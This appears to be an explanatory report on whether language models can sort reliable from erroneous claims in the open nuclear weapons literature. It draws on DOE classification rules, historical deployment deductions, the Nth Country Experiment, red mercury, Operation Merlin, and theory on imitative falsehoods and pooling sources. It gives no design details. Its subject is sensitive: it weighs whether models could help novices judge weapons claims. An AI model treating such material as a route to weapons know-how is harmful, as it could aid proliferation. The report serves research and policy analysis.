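# Whether language models can sort reliable from erroneous claims in open nuclear weapons literature

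## What the open nuclear weapons literature is and why officials do not correct it

The open literature on nuclear weapons is everything publicly available on the subject, including declassified reports, official histories, physics textbooks, memoirs, newspaper investigations, think-tank estimates and hobbyists' web pages. It mixes sound physics with guesses, honest mistakes and some fraud. The US government considers parts of it still classified, even though anyone can buy or download them. Scientists and officials with access to the real records are best placed to say which parts are right, but a rule forbids them from doing so.

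Much of this writing is now in the training data of language models. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, the training corpus, gathered mostly from the web and books. Unless they filter out a subject, the corpus includes both good and bad accounts of it.

If a model trained on that mixture can tell the true claims from the false ones, a novice could use it to judge which parts of the literature to believe, which used to take years of study or a well-informed friend. Otherwise, the model will repeat errors as fluently as facts, and a novice who relies on it will adopt those errors. That would provide some protection, though nobody designed it and nobody knows how large it is. It would also make the model a bad guide for historians and reporters with harmless questions.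 Researchers have published almost no direct tests of whether models can make this distinction, partly because of the secrecy rules.

Sorting ability is how well a reader or a model separates true claims from false ones in a mixed body of writing. Measuring it requires an answer key, a set of claims that someone independently knows to be true or false. Calibration is the match between the confidence a model states and the share of its answers that are right. If 60 percent of the claims in a collection are true, a model that rates every one of them 60 percent likely to be true is perfectly calibrated but has no sorting ability. Retrieval is a model's use of documents it fetches while answering, as opposed to what it learned in training. A fetched page usually comes with an author, a date and competing pages to compare it with, all of which may be missing for a claim learned in training.

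### The kinds of claim in the literature

Some claims in the open literature come from the government itself. In December 1993, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary disclosed that the United States had kept a fifth of its nuclear tests secret and released information on plutonium production, according to the Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997). The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that ran a project on government secrecy, says in a review of Alex Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data* that within a few years she had also released a complete list of US tests with their yields (the energy each explosion released). The group's index of *Selected Energy Department Documents on Secrecy and Security Policy* includes official totals for the US stockpile from 1962 to 2014. Such releases are the closest thing the public has to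 an answer key, but officials choose what goes into them. Wellerstein observes that governments have released some facts partly to defend withholding others.

Other claims circulate for years without official confirmation and prove correct when the government declassifies the fact. Outside researchers also infer facts by comparing budgets, photographs and partly redacted histories to work out the missing words. Their inferences can be very good, but they can also be wrong, as when researchers concluded in 1999 that the United States had once stored nuclear weapons in Iceland. Speculation rests on less evidence, but it can be hard to distinguish from inference in print because authors who repeat someone else's guess often omit qualifiers such as "perhaps."

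Unlike all of these, hoaxes and planted falsehoods are meant to deceive. Swindlers have peddled "red mercury," a supposed weapons material, since around the end of the Soviet Union. Governments plant falsehoods to mislead rivals, and outside readers cannot count them because a successful one looks like any other claim.

Readers can check only some of this for themselves. The 1997 review group, chaired by the physicist Albert Narath, had to decide which information was worth classifying, and it sorted information by how well secrecy can protect it. Subjective information, as the group called it, records human decisions, such as military plans or shipping dates, and outsiders cannot derive it. Scientific information describes nature, so skilled investigators can find it independently, given time and resources. Technical information, about methods and devices, falls between the two, because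 there may be several ways to reach the same end.

The group had spies and foreign laboratories in mind, but its division also helps in sorting reliable claims from erroneous ones. Nobody can calculate where a bomb was stored in 1960, so a model can judge a claim about that only from testimony, and more testimony doesn't help if it all descends from one mistaken author. A claim in basic physics has to fit with the rest of physics, so a model may be able to check it. For technical claims, disagreement between sources is a poor sign of error, because two accounts can differ without either being wrong.

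### Restricted Data and the "born secret" idea

US law has a separate category for nuclear information, called Restricted Data. Congress created it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and revised it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which still governs it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified or removed from the category. The government has removed nearly everything about civilian energy. The definition does not require the data to be correct.

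Ordinarily, information becomes classified when an official decides to classify it. Restricted Data is instead "born classified," or "born secret," meaning that anything that fits the definition is classified from the start and stays classified until someone releases it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart A—Introduction*, even new information that fits the definition counts as classified until the Department of Energy's Director of Classification makes a decision about it.

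A related category, Formerly Restricted Data, is still classified despite its name. The name means only that the Departments of Energy and Defense have agreed to treat the information as a military matter. *Introduction to DOE Classification* (2017), a set of Department of Energy training slides, gives weapon yields, stockpile size, and current and former weapon locations as examples.

The born-secret doctrine applies even to people who have never worked for the government. In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson of Princeton describe the Act as covering even a student who works something out alone. Under the regulation, however, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify private work. They must do so in writing, and the department must then announce that the work has been classified. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a model whose weights anyone can download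 might itself be born secret if people can extract restricted information from it. For a model behind a company's filters, the doctrine might apply only to the outputs. This is a legal argument, not a ruling, but it gives developers a reason to be careful about what they test and publish.

Unauthorized disclosure doesn't by itself declassify Restricted Data, although officials must consider declassification when a disclosure is authoritative or credible enough. Classified facts can therefore sit in a library for decades alongside errors, and both look the same to readers without a clearance.

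### What the no-comment rule forbids

Classification Bulletin GEN-16, the Department of Energy's *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014), sets the rules for the department's employees and contractors who have access to classified information. The 2014 revision replaced "public domain" with "open literature" because "public domain" strictly means work without copyright, and many of the books in question are under copyright.

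The bulletin defines a comment as any activity that would let a person without clearance locate classified information, or confirm that it is classified or technically accurate. An employee may read, own, print pages from or pass on an unmarked book that contains classified passages, but may not write in the margin that a passage is accurate. An employee may collect publications on nuclear weapons in general, but may not limit the collection to those that contain classified information, because a book's presence there would then reveal that it contains some. A footnote may cite a well-known work if the vast majority of the work is unclassified and the footnote doesn't point to the classified part.

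Documents that carry classification stamps get stricter treatment. The stamps are often out of date (the National Archives has released old papers with the stamps still on them), and only the agency that produced a document can determine whether it is still classified. Until it does, an employee who comes across the document online may look at it but must report it and must not save or email it.

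The department bars people from confirming what anyone can read because, by its reasoning, confirmation can add to the damage done by a leak. A published claim is one among many, and readers have to guess whether to trust it. A comment from someone who has seen the real documents removes the need to guess. Chavez (2020) told staff at Sandia National Laboratories in a training course, *DOE Gen-16 Rev 2 "No Comment" Policy*, that outsiders "may not feel certain of what they see or hear" until a cleared person comments on it.

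The rule is one reason a test of the ability to sort nuclear claims is so hard to publish. Such a test needs an answer key, and a cleared physicist who made one by marking a few hundred published claims right or wrong would break the rule with each mark.

The policy has exceptions. Employees speaking in an official capacity may discuss a fact they know is unclassified. The department also has formal procedures for discussing classified material in the open literature when safety, the environment or public health may require it. The Pentagon's equivalent rule covers the location of weapons. Officials must neither confirm nor deny the presence of weapons at any place, even one "thought to be known or obvious," according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Exceptions to the "No Comment" Rule on Nuclear Weapons* (2015). After a nuclear accident inside the United States, however, they must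 tell the public whether weapons are present when safety or widespread alarm requires it. Anyone who intentionally confirms a classified claim outside these exceptions risks penalties ranging from administrative to criminal.

The bulletin appears not to have changed since 2014. The department's list of *Statutes, Regulations, and Directives for Classification Program* still gave Revision 2 in August 2026. There is no sign of a Revision 3, although the list is not fully up to date. Its entry on the main regulation still refers to an executive order replaced in 2009.

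The regulation behind the bulletin has changed more. The department rewrote it in December 2018 under the title *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, and the no-comment rule, once section 1045.22, is now section 1045.65. The old wording covered "classified information in the public domain." The new wording also bars insiders from commenting on information they only suspect is classified.

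The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), which followed a presidential order on energy rules, would have ended the entire no-comment regulation five years after taking effect unless the department extended it. The department withdrew that rule on July 9 after objections, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), but an identical proposal was still pending. The no-comment regulation remained in force in August.

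### Why officials leave false claims alone

The department trains its employees not to ridicule published weapon designs, even a design that could never work and so might seem to contain no secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Classified and Public* describes a training briefing from October 2014 that gives examples of what an employee should not say. In one example, the employee hopes that terrorists read a certain article because the weapon design in it "was a joke."

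The trouble is that denials give meaning to silence. Take an invented case, in which half the published claims on some subject are true and officials deny 80 percent of the false ones while saying nothing about the rest. Out of 100 claims, 50 true ones and 10 false ones go undenied. A reader who just waits for the denials can now believe any surviving claim with 83 percent confidence instead of 50. In general, if a share *p* of the claims is true and officials deny a share *d* of the false ones, the chance that an undenied claim is true is

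*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)),

which stays at *p* only when *d* is zero (or when the claims were all true or all false to begin with). The officials in the example have confirmed nothing, and they have still given away a good part of the answer key.

"No comment" has the same weakness if people use it selectively, and GEN-16 warns about this. An employee who discusses ten facts and then declines to discuss an eleventh can imply that the eleventh is classified. The department therefore suggests answering every question on a subject, such as yields or storage sites, with a reply like "We do not comment on this type of information." The training briefing applies the same reasoning to small talk. If an acquaintance is surprised that there were weapons in some country, and that fact is classified, the employee should not say "I thought everyone knew that" but can use an approved reply such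 as "I never really thought about it."

Official silence protects errors as well as secrets. A wrong figure can stay in the literature for decades, copied by later authors, without a correction from the people best able to supply one. This affects what a model can learn. In medicine, recognized experts tend to rebut popular mistakes publicly, and their rebuttals enter the training corpus along with the mistakes. Physicists and historians without clearances often dispute each other's claims about nuclear weapons in print, but the literature mostly lacks rebuttals from people who have seen the classified documents.

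### A known yield that nobody could confirm

The B-53 thermonuclear bomb was once the highest-yield weapon in the US arsenal. Its yield was 9 megatons, a figure public sources had given for decades; the Federation of American Scientists pointed to a web page from 1997. The figure was officially secret until November 20, 2014, when the Departments of Defense and Energy jointly declassified it. Until then, government employees risked a penalty for acknowledging it, and reviewers had to remove it from historical documents before releasing them.

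Officials confirmed the 9-megaton figure that November, but the figure itself did not change. A reader who believed it in 2013 was right but could not check it against an official source. Someone who argued in 2013 that the figure must be doubtful because no official had ever confirmed it would have been wrong, since official silence was not evidence for or against it. Wide repetition did not prove the figure either, since people also repeat errors.

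Cases like this partly make up for the missing answer key. Researchers could collect what public sources said about a fact before its declassification and score those statements against the official version. The sample would be skewed, because officials decide what to release and in what order, and outsiders cannot tell whether public guesses about still-secret facts are better or worse. Any language model trained on text from after 2014 may also have absorbed the official announcement, so asking it for the yield of the B-53 may test its memory more than its judgement.

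### When the government objects: the *Progressive* case

The government can't stay silent if it wants a court to stop a publication, because it has to explain why. In 1979 the writer Howard Morland, who had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees, wrote an article about the hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive*, a political magazine. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act to block publication. According to Zhang and Henderson, its lawyers argued that even if the information was publicly available, bringing certain concepts together for the first time was dangerous. The judge, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper had published related material, and the magazine printed the article in its November issue.

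Before the lawsuit, the article was a reconstruction by a journalist with no official standing. In the suit, the US government told a federal court that the article was Restricted Data and too dangerous to print. GEN-16 did not yet exist in its present form, but the suit was a comment by its definition because it publicly confirmed that the article touched on classified matters. A reader who couldn't judge the physics could easily take that confirmation as a sign that the article was accurate too.

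The lawsuit is weaker evidence of the article's accuracy than it seems. The legal definition of Restricted Data does not require the information to be correct, so a government may well object to an article that is partly wrong. An objection to a whole text also doesn't show which sentences prompted it. Still, officials seldom go to court over something they think worthless, so readers who heard of the suit had some reason to raise their estimate of the article.

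The regulation still has a milder form of the same problem. When the Secretary of Energy classifies private work, the department must publish a notice in the *Federal Register*. The notice need not give any details, but it reveals that someone outside the government has produced something the government wants to keep secret. The department issued one in June 2001 about a privately developed isotope separation process.

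## How well people have sorted the claims

Historians, reporters and physicists have been sorting reliable claims from erroneous ones in the open literature for as long as it has existed, mostly without learning how well they did. In a few cases, enough of the truth has since come out to check their judgments. These cases are not a fair sample, because people remember the spectacular successes and blunders and forget the rest. But they do show that the sorters relied on some mixture of their own expertise, independent evidence and the reactions of officials who knew the answer.

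### The blacked-out names

By 1999 the Pentagon had released a censored version of a top-secret history of where it kept nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1977. One appendix listed places outside the 48 contiguous states alphabetically, with the types of weapon each had hosted and when they arrived and left. The censors left nine names legible, including Cuba, Guam and West Germany, and blacked out the other 18.

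In *Where They Were*, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* cover story in late 1999, Norris, Arkin and Burr tried to restore the missing names. They were well qualified. Robert S. Norris was an analyst at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that tracked nuclear arsenals. William Arkin had co-written an early book on nuclear bases around the world. William Burr ran a nuclear history project at the National Security Archive, a private research group in Washington that obtains and publishes declassified documents. The names were in alphabetical order, so a blacked-out name between Cuba and Guam could be only one of a few places, and they could compare the dates beside it with what they knew from other documents. They wrote that this was "not terribly difficult." They named 17 of the 18 places and said they could not identify the other, which came between Canada and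 Cuba.

One of the 17 was wrong. An entry listed between Hawaii and Johnston Island was for a place that had held bomb components from February 1956 to June 1966, and complete bombs from September 1956 until late 1959. The paper said this was clearly Iceland, citing an official volume on air force bases. According to that volume, the base at Keflavik, in Iceland, began accommodating aircraft of the Strategic Air Command (the US long-range bomber force) in 1955–1956, and the command's activities there ended in 1959–1960. The paper called this a "perfect fit," but the dates fitted only the complete bombs. If the place was Iceland, the components had stayed for about six years after the bomber command left.

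The article's reasoning about Greenland looks much the same, and its conclusion there was correct. The entry between Cuba and Guam showed bombs arriving in February 1958 and leaving by the end of the year. The authors knew that a unit of the kind that looked after nuclear bombs had been at Thule, in Greenland, from January to December 1958. But they also had another kind of evidence for Greenland. In 1995 the US government had told Denmark about four bombs at Thule in a secret letter that was soon made public. For Iceland they offered only alphabetical order and the dates. Matching dates were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the Strategic Air Command was moving through bases all over the world in those years.

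Officials objected almost at once. *U.S. Once Deployed 12,000 Atom Arms in 2 Dozen Nations* (Miller, 1999), a *New York Times* report published on October 20, quoted a spokesman at Iceland's embassy who saw no reason to suspect that the country had ever stored nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, told Miller that the government would neither confirm nor deny the presence of weapons on foreign soil. He then said that at least one of the authors' deductions was incorrect, without saying which. Six days later, Robert Sorenson, the second-ranking diplomat at the US embassy in Reykjavik, declined to "fill in the names" that the censors had removed, but said that the conclusion about Iceland was wrong (Disarmament Diplomacy, *Report on Cold War Custody & Deployment of US Nuclear Weapons*, 1999).

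The denial ruled out a wrong answer but did not supply the right one, which came from readers. *How much did Japan know?*, the early 2000 follow-up by Norris, Arkin and Burr, describes the calls and e-mails that followed their first article. People proposed many names for the missing "C", including Ceylon, Chile, Colombia, Christmas Island and the Canal Zone. Daniel Long, a sociolinguist at Tokyo Metropolitan University, suggested Chichi Jima, a small Japanese island that the United States occupied until 1968. A well-informed Japanese source then sent what the follow-up calls a "smoking gun" for Chichi Jima, along with evidence of weapons on Iwo Jima, another occupied island and another name that begins with "I."

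The authors searched the archives and questioned veterans who had served on the islands. They found a memorandum recording that the navy had put one complete weapon into storage on Chichi Jima by February 6, 1956, which matched the date in the appendix. They concluded that the two missing names were Chichi Jima and Iwo Jima. They seem to have been looking for countries before this, because the title of the appendix described deployments "by country," even though the legible names included islands as small as Midway. This may explain both of their failures.

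### How good was the score?

The follow-up says the researchers correctly identified 25 of the 27 blacked-out countries. That is too generous, since the Pentagon had blacked out only 18 names and supplied the other nine. Without those nine, the researchers got 16 of 18 right, or 16 of the 17 they were willing to guess, which is still very good. They were right to leave the "C" blank, so their main fault was being too sure about the "I."

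They scored their own guesses, though, and the Pentagon has never published a complete list to check them against. By objecting only to Iceland by name, officials made the other 16 guesses more believable, which official silence is meant to prevent. But they may also have left another error uncorrected. Better confirmation has come for individual places. Donald Gregg, a former US ambassador to South Korea, confirmed to Miller that American nuclear weapons had been there. Confirmation for Okinawa came later, when the Department of Energy and Department of Defense's *Declassification Determination* disclosed that the United States had kept nuclear weapons on the island before returning it to Japan in 1972.

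In February 2016, the US government declassified the fact that it had kept nuclear weapons on Okinawa. The Federation of American Scientists' *"Fact of" Nuclear Weapons on Okinawa Declassified* noted that Wikipedia already included this fact, citing the 1999 article by three researchers. Readers who had trusted Wikipedia were right years before an official would confirm the claim. But Wikipedia was repeating the article, so it did not provide independent evidence.

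The score also depends on how hard the questions were. By Burr's own account, the deployments in Canada, Britain and West Germany were already well documented. Britain and West Germany were among the nine names that the Pentagon supplied, but Canada was one of the 18, and the experts knew a good deal about several others before they opened the document. Sixteen out of 18 therefore measures how well experts filled gaps in a subject they already knew, with an alphabetical list to narrow the choice. It doesn't justify expecting the same success from them on 18 claims picked at random from the open literature.

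### An error that outlived its correction

Newspapers repeated the Iceland claim before anyone had corrected it. Miller's report named Iceland in its opening paragraph, though she gave the doubts further down. The next day, in *In Cold War, US Hid Nuclear Arms in 15 Nations*, Pincus (1999) reported in the *Washington Post* that the United States had introduced bombs into Iceland and Morocco without their leaders' knowledge. The claim had started as a guess about a blacked-out word, but Pincus stated it as fact and added a further detail. Copies of both stories are still available on other websites.

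The original announcement, the National Security Archive's *United States Secretly Deployed Nuclear Bombs In 27 Countries and Territories* (1999), is also still online. One heading names Iceland, along with Japan and Greenland, as a "non-nuclear" place where the United States stationed weapons. The page quotes Norris as saying that there is at last "authoritative information" about them. Further down, it explains that the authors had to deduce many of the names, but adds that this "was not difficult." The page has no correction or link to one.

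The National Security Archive published a correction, *U.S. Nuclear Weapons on Chichi Jima and Iwo Jima*, on a separate page on December 13, 1999. In it, Norris acknowledges that he and his co-authors "incorrectly identified Iceland," and the page lists the documents behind the new answer. Only one declassified document on the list discloses the decision to put weapons on Chichi Jima. Readers who find both pages can tell which to believe from the dates and Norris's admission. But the October page has a respected publisher, three named experts and a genuine Pentagon document, so anyone who finds only that page comes away with the wrong country, even if they follow the usual advice about checking who wrote it.

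The guess was reasonable, because the US Atlantic Command wanted a nuclear storage site in Iceland, according to the headings of the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy toward Iceland, 1951-1960*. The American ambassador objected to a covert deployment there because discovery could have driven Iceland out of NATO. When the Archive released these documents in 2016, it described the absence of deployed weapons as a "settled issue," but Veal (2016), in *Iceland Debates Whether It Hosted Nuclear Weapons*, found that some Icelanders were not persuaded. A 1960 draft reply to Iceland's foreign minister contained an assurance that the United States had neither stored weapons there nor moved them through Keflavik, but the formal reply is still classified. Peace campaigners had also collected stories of weapons passing through, including one from an American who said he had shared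 a military flight with nuclear material in the 1980s. These stories are about transit, while the 1999 correction was about storage, so both could be true. The dispute cannot be settled without treating the two claims separately.

### When the official record is wrong

The US government's denial about Iceland appears to have been true, but other official statements from the same period were false, including some about Greenland. Denmark, which had jurisdiction over Greenland, banned nuclear weapons from its territory in 1957. In January 1968 an American bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed on the ice near Thule, and officials of both countries insisted that it had approached only because of an emergency. Kristensen's *Secrecy On A Sliding Scale* describes air force records, declassified in the 1990s, that contradicted them. Nuclear-armed bombers had routinely flown over Greenland for years,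 and this one had been circling above the base on a secret mission to watch its radar.

The second statement came in July 1995, when the Danish foreign minister, after meeting the US defense secretary, assured reporters that nobody had ever kept nuclear weapons on the ground in Greenland. Days later, the US acknowledged in its letter the four complete bombs of 1958 and 48 air defense weapons kept at Thule from December 1959 until the summer of 1965. The minister was passing on an assurance from people who had not yet searched their own files, or had not yet shared what they found, so he does not seem to have lied.

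Even the Pentagon's secret history was incomplete. Kristensen lists weapons at Thule that the history leaves out, including 15 bombs without their nuclear cores that the United States had told Denmark about in 1995. Arkin told Miller that the list of places omitted Libya and the Azores, where other declassified documents showed American weapons. Someone who had guessed all 18 names correctly would have reproduced the list's omissions. Any test of sorting ability that uses one official document as its answer key has the same problem, since a reader who disagrees with the key will sometimes be right.

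Documents from separate offices did more to settle the Greenland story than any official statement. The Defense Department's reviewers deleted Greenland from the history, but about a month after its release the air force issued a 1958 list of bomb locations that included Thule. Air force officials told Kristensen that each department reviews papers in its own way and that the decision often depends on one person. Researchers owe many of their successes to such inconsistencies.

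### The Nth Country Experiment

Knowledge of physics helps people assess scientific claims. In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began an experiment to find out how far physicists could get with the open literature. Officials were worried about the "Nth country," meaning whichever state might be next to get the bomb. The laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to produce a credible weapon design from unclassified sources alone. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left for a regular job at the laboratory in 1966. The laboratory had planned on one year, but the experiment took three.

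The National Security Archive (2025) published newly declassified papers on how the Nth Country Experiment worked. The three physicists could use the laboratory's computers and ask for unclassified technical help, but they had to stay away from classified material. They still needed security clearances, because any weapon design information they worked out for themselves would be classified as soon as they produced it. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the final report, explained that this rule was meant to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions," which could have confirmed a guess. The physicists therefore had to rely on what they read and what they could calculate.

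All three physicists were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. When someone at a later briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested they could not. The laboratory was strict in choosing physicists, especially recent graduates, and looked for people who had already shown they could do independent research. The three also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the Manhattan Project's scientists had not known, and they could draw on two decades of published physics.

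How well the physicists did is still in dispute. The summary of *No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003) makes the strong claim that three young researchers "with no nuclear knowledge" showed they could design a working atom bomb. A State Department notice about one of the briefings provides some official support, describing the result as a "workable" design. Frank told his audiences that the only unclassified facts about the experiment were that the physicists had used only unclassified sources and that they had succeeded. Dobson recalled decades later that Frank had told them privately their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang."

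The strongest doubts come from two of the laboratory's scientists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, who wrote a critique for the 1967 report. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, collected the few sentences of it that the censors left. The laboratory's calculations, made with better computer programs, had disagreed with the physicists' figures, and the critics thought that confidence in the expected yield was "unwarranted." Wellerstein found nothing in the report to suggest that anyone except the participants expected the design to work as planned. He concluded that people should stop citing the experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) also treats the experiment's success as undetermined.

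The 2025 papers weaken Wellerstein's point, since they show that Frank and at least one State Department official did call the experiment a success. They don't settle the matter, because the official had heard a briefing and may have been repeating it, and the released text doesn't explain what Frank meant by success. Nobody built or tested the device, and reviewers have deleted the report's main conclusions and most of the design description and critique. According to the museum's account, Dobson and Selden briefed people with clearances after three years of written messages. Civilian officials looked stunned and weapons scientists looked unsurprised, which the two men took as a sign that they had succeeded.

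The reviewers also deleted the bibliography and every discussion of the open sources, which weakens the experiment as evidence about sorting more than the dispute over its result does. Outsiders do not know which claims the physicists met, which they rejected, or how many false ones they accepted. The physicists may have sorted the literature very well, or they may have trusted little of it and worked out what they needed from textbook physics, which would show that good physicists can get by without sorting. Either way, it took a strong team years of work with a large computer, and the critics thought even this team was too sure of its answer.

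Accounts of the experiment also contain errors. The *Guardian* reported in 2003 that the experiment was a US Army project, but the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003) pointed out that the army had not run it.

### Red mercury

Red mercury shows how badly people can sort claims when they want to believe them. Sellers said this supposed Soviet secret had various powers, nearly always including some use in nuclear weapons, and asked enormous prices for it. Their customers were smugglers, middlemen and would-be terrorists, few of whom could have checked the science. The journalist C. J. Chivers reported in *The Doomsday Scam* (2015) that the Islamic State was still looking for it more than two decades after the Soviet collapse. He also described people in southern Africa who died breaking open land mines because they had heard the mines contained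 it.

Samuel Cohen, the American physicist known as the inventor of the neutron bomb, argued publicly that red mercury was real and dangerous. In Britain, Channel 4 broadcast two documentaries that took the story seriously, and the reporters Peter Hounam and Steve McQuillan published a book on it in 1995. Cohen knew far more about nuclear weapons than nearly anyone who read him, so a reader who deferred to the most expert source available could have believed in red mercury.

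Chemical analysis provided the main evidence against red mercury. When police seized samples, laboratories found ordinary mercury, common mercury compounds or other cheap materials. No seller ever produced a sample with the advertised properties. There was also reason to doubt the story without a laboratory, because sellers disagreed about what the substance was and what it did, as one would expect if none of them had any.

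American and Russian officials were unusually willing to comment on red mercury and publicly called it a fraud. In 2004 a spokesman for the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, dismissed it as malarkey. These denials should have counted for a good deal, but committed believers took them as signs of a cover-up. Someone who treats both silence and denial as confirmation can't use official reactions to tell reliable claims from erroneous ones.

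The agency made its remark in response to news from Britain, where police had arrested three men in September 2004 after an undercover newspaper reporter discussed red mercury with them in a sting. The prosecutors told the jury that it did not matter whether the substance existed, because the charge was about what the men had intended. The jury acquitted all three in 2006.

Red mercury fooled many people, but it was an easier case than most because the sellers were offering a physical substance that a buyer could test. Many false claims in the open literature come with nothing to test. The swindlers were also after money and had no reason to make their story withstand a serious check, whereas a government that plants a falsehood has more patience and better scientists.

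### Planted and suspected falsehoods

In 2000, in what is now known as Operation Merlin, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had a Russian engineer deliver weapon blueprints to Iran's mission to the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna. The CIA had deliberately put flaws in the blueprints, hoping that Iranian engineers would waste years on a device that could not work. The journalist James Risen revealed the operation in his book *State of War* (2006). By his account, the Russian quickly saw that something was wrong with the drawings and enclosed a letter hinting to the Iranians that they would need his help.

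If Risen is right, an experienced Russian engineer caught the falsehood by expertise alone, but he knew that the drawings came from the CIA, which gave him a strong reason to look for something wrong. The Iranians were supposed to think they came from a scientist who needed money. Risen's version is also disputed. CIA witnesses rejected his picture of a bungled operation at the 2015 trial of Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer whom the jury convicted of leaking the story to him. The public record does not show whether anyone in Iran believed the blueprints, checked them or used them. We therefore know from the best-known case of planted nuclear information that a government tried it, but we learn almost nothing about how well the targets could sort true claims from false ones.

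It may also have made the evidence harder for others to sort. After the trial made CIA papers public, two Western diplomats told Bloomberg in February 2015 that international inspectors might need to reassess some of their evidence about Iran's past weapons work. An inspector who finds a document in a government's files years later may have trouble telling whether the government's own engineers wrote it or a foreign agency planted it for them to read.

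In the 1940s, Soviet spies sent their country's scientists a great deal of material that was too good to trust easily. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes how the scientists handled it. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet project, first read the intelligence files early in 1943. In a memorandum that March, he asked whether the reports might have been invented to mislead Soviet science. He noted that this was hard to determine because Soviet laboratories did not yet have the equipment to repeat much of the work. After studying the files, he judged them genuine.

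At that stage he could rely only on his expertise as a physicist, and the reports made sense to him and were consistent. Independent evidence came later, from comparing sources inside the American project. Two of them, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, did not know about each other's spying, so agreement between them was real confirmation. Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the Soviet project, remained suspicious and threatened his intelligence officers with prison if the material turned out to be disinformation. Only a few scientists were allowed to see it. The rest made measurements and calculations without knowing that an answer already existed, so their results and the spies' reports could be checked against each other.

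The Soviet physicists checked the spies' material about as thoroughly as anyone could. This was very expensive, because a large state program had to repeat work that the spies had supposedly saved it from doing, so it gives little idea of what a small group could manage. The success of the first Soviet test, in August 1949, doesn't show that the physicists were good at catching lies, because most of what the spies sent was genuine and a far more trusting reader would have made few mistakes with it.

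## What a model can learn in theory from a corpus of true and false claims

Norris and his co-authors questioned veterans, police had red mercury analyzed in laboratories, and Soviet physicists repeated the measurements that spies had reported. A language model in training can do none of this. It gets only text, and nobody has marked the sentences true or false, so any sorting ability it acquires has to come from patterns in the writing and from whatever reasoning it can do with what it has learned.

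### Why predicting text rewards repetition

Training adjusts a model so that it gives high probability to the words that actually come next in its corpus. The usual penalty, called cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the real next word. Suppose ten documents contain the same sentence about where the United States kept a certain bomb, and seven of them end it with one place and three with another. A model that gives the more common ending a probability of *q* pays an average penalty of

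−0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *q* is 0.7. The bomb's actual location does not appear in the expression. If the seven documents are wrong, the model still does best by giving their answer 70 percent.

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) use the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that are highly likely given a model's training text. They contrast these with mistakes that come from learning the text badly, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 answering 14812 for 1241 × 123. A bigger model should make fewer mistakes from poor learning but more imitative ones, because it matches its corpus more closely. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

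The larger models were generally less truthful across the test's 817 questions. But the questions were designed to elicit popular misconceptions, and the researchers had discarded many that GPT-3 consistently got right, so the scores don't show how often models repeat myths in ordinary use. Developers now also put models through post-training, which rewards good answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that this reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Post-training works best where somebody can tell the developers which answers are good, but the people who could judge a disputed claim about nuclear weapons are usually not allowed to comment.

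Some of the theory about false output does not consider whether statements are true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one influential framework, by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defines a fact as any statement that the source of the documents can produce. By this definition, a model trained on a library of mistaken books would make no errors as long as it invented nothing. Such results concern whether a model stays faithful to its corpus, so they don't help when the corpus is wrong.

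### Pooling independent errors

A reader can do better than any one source by combining several. Take a yes-or-no question and nine sources, each of which is right 70 percent of the time, with mistakes that have nothing to do with one another. The majority is right if at least five of them are, which has a probability of

Σ C(9, *k*) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 5 to *k* = 9,

or about 90 percent. If the nine are copies of a single source, they all stand or fall together and the majority is right only 70 percent of the time. And if each is right only 40 percent of the time, because a popular myth has misled most authors, then voting makes things worse, and the majority of nine independent sources is right about 27 percent of the time.

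Partial copying can do the same damage. If five of the nine sources repeat one author and the other four work independently, the five always decide the vote, so it is right only as often as that author, 70 percent of the time. A reader who noticed the copying and counted the five as one would have five independent sources, and their majority would be right about 84 percent of the time.

When a question has many possible answers, the right one can be the most common even if most sources are wrong, as long as their mistakes don't concentrate on one wrong answer. For example, if 40 percent of sources correctly name the country that hosted a weapon and the rest are split evenly among twelve wrong countries, each wrong country is named by only 5 percent.

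Sources also differ in reliability, so a good vote should be weighted. If a source is right with probability *p* on a yes-or-no question, its testimony multiplies the odds in favor of its answer by *p*/(1 − *p*). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and each source gets a weight of

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

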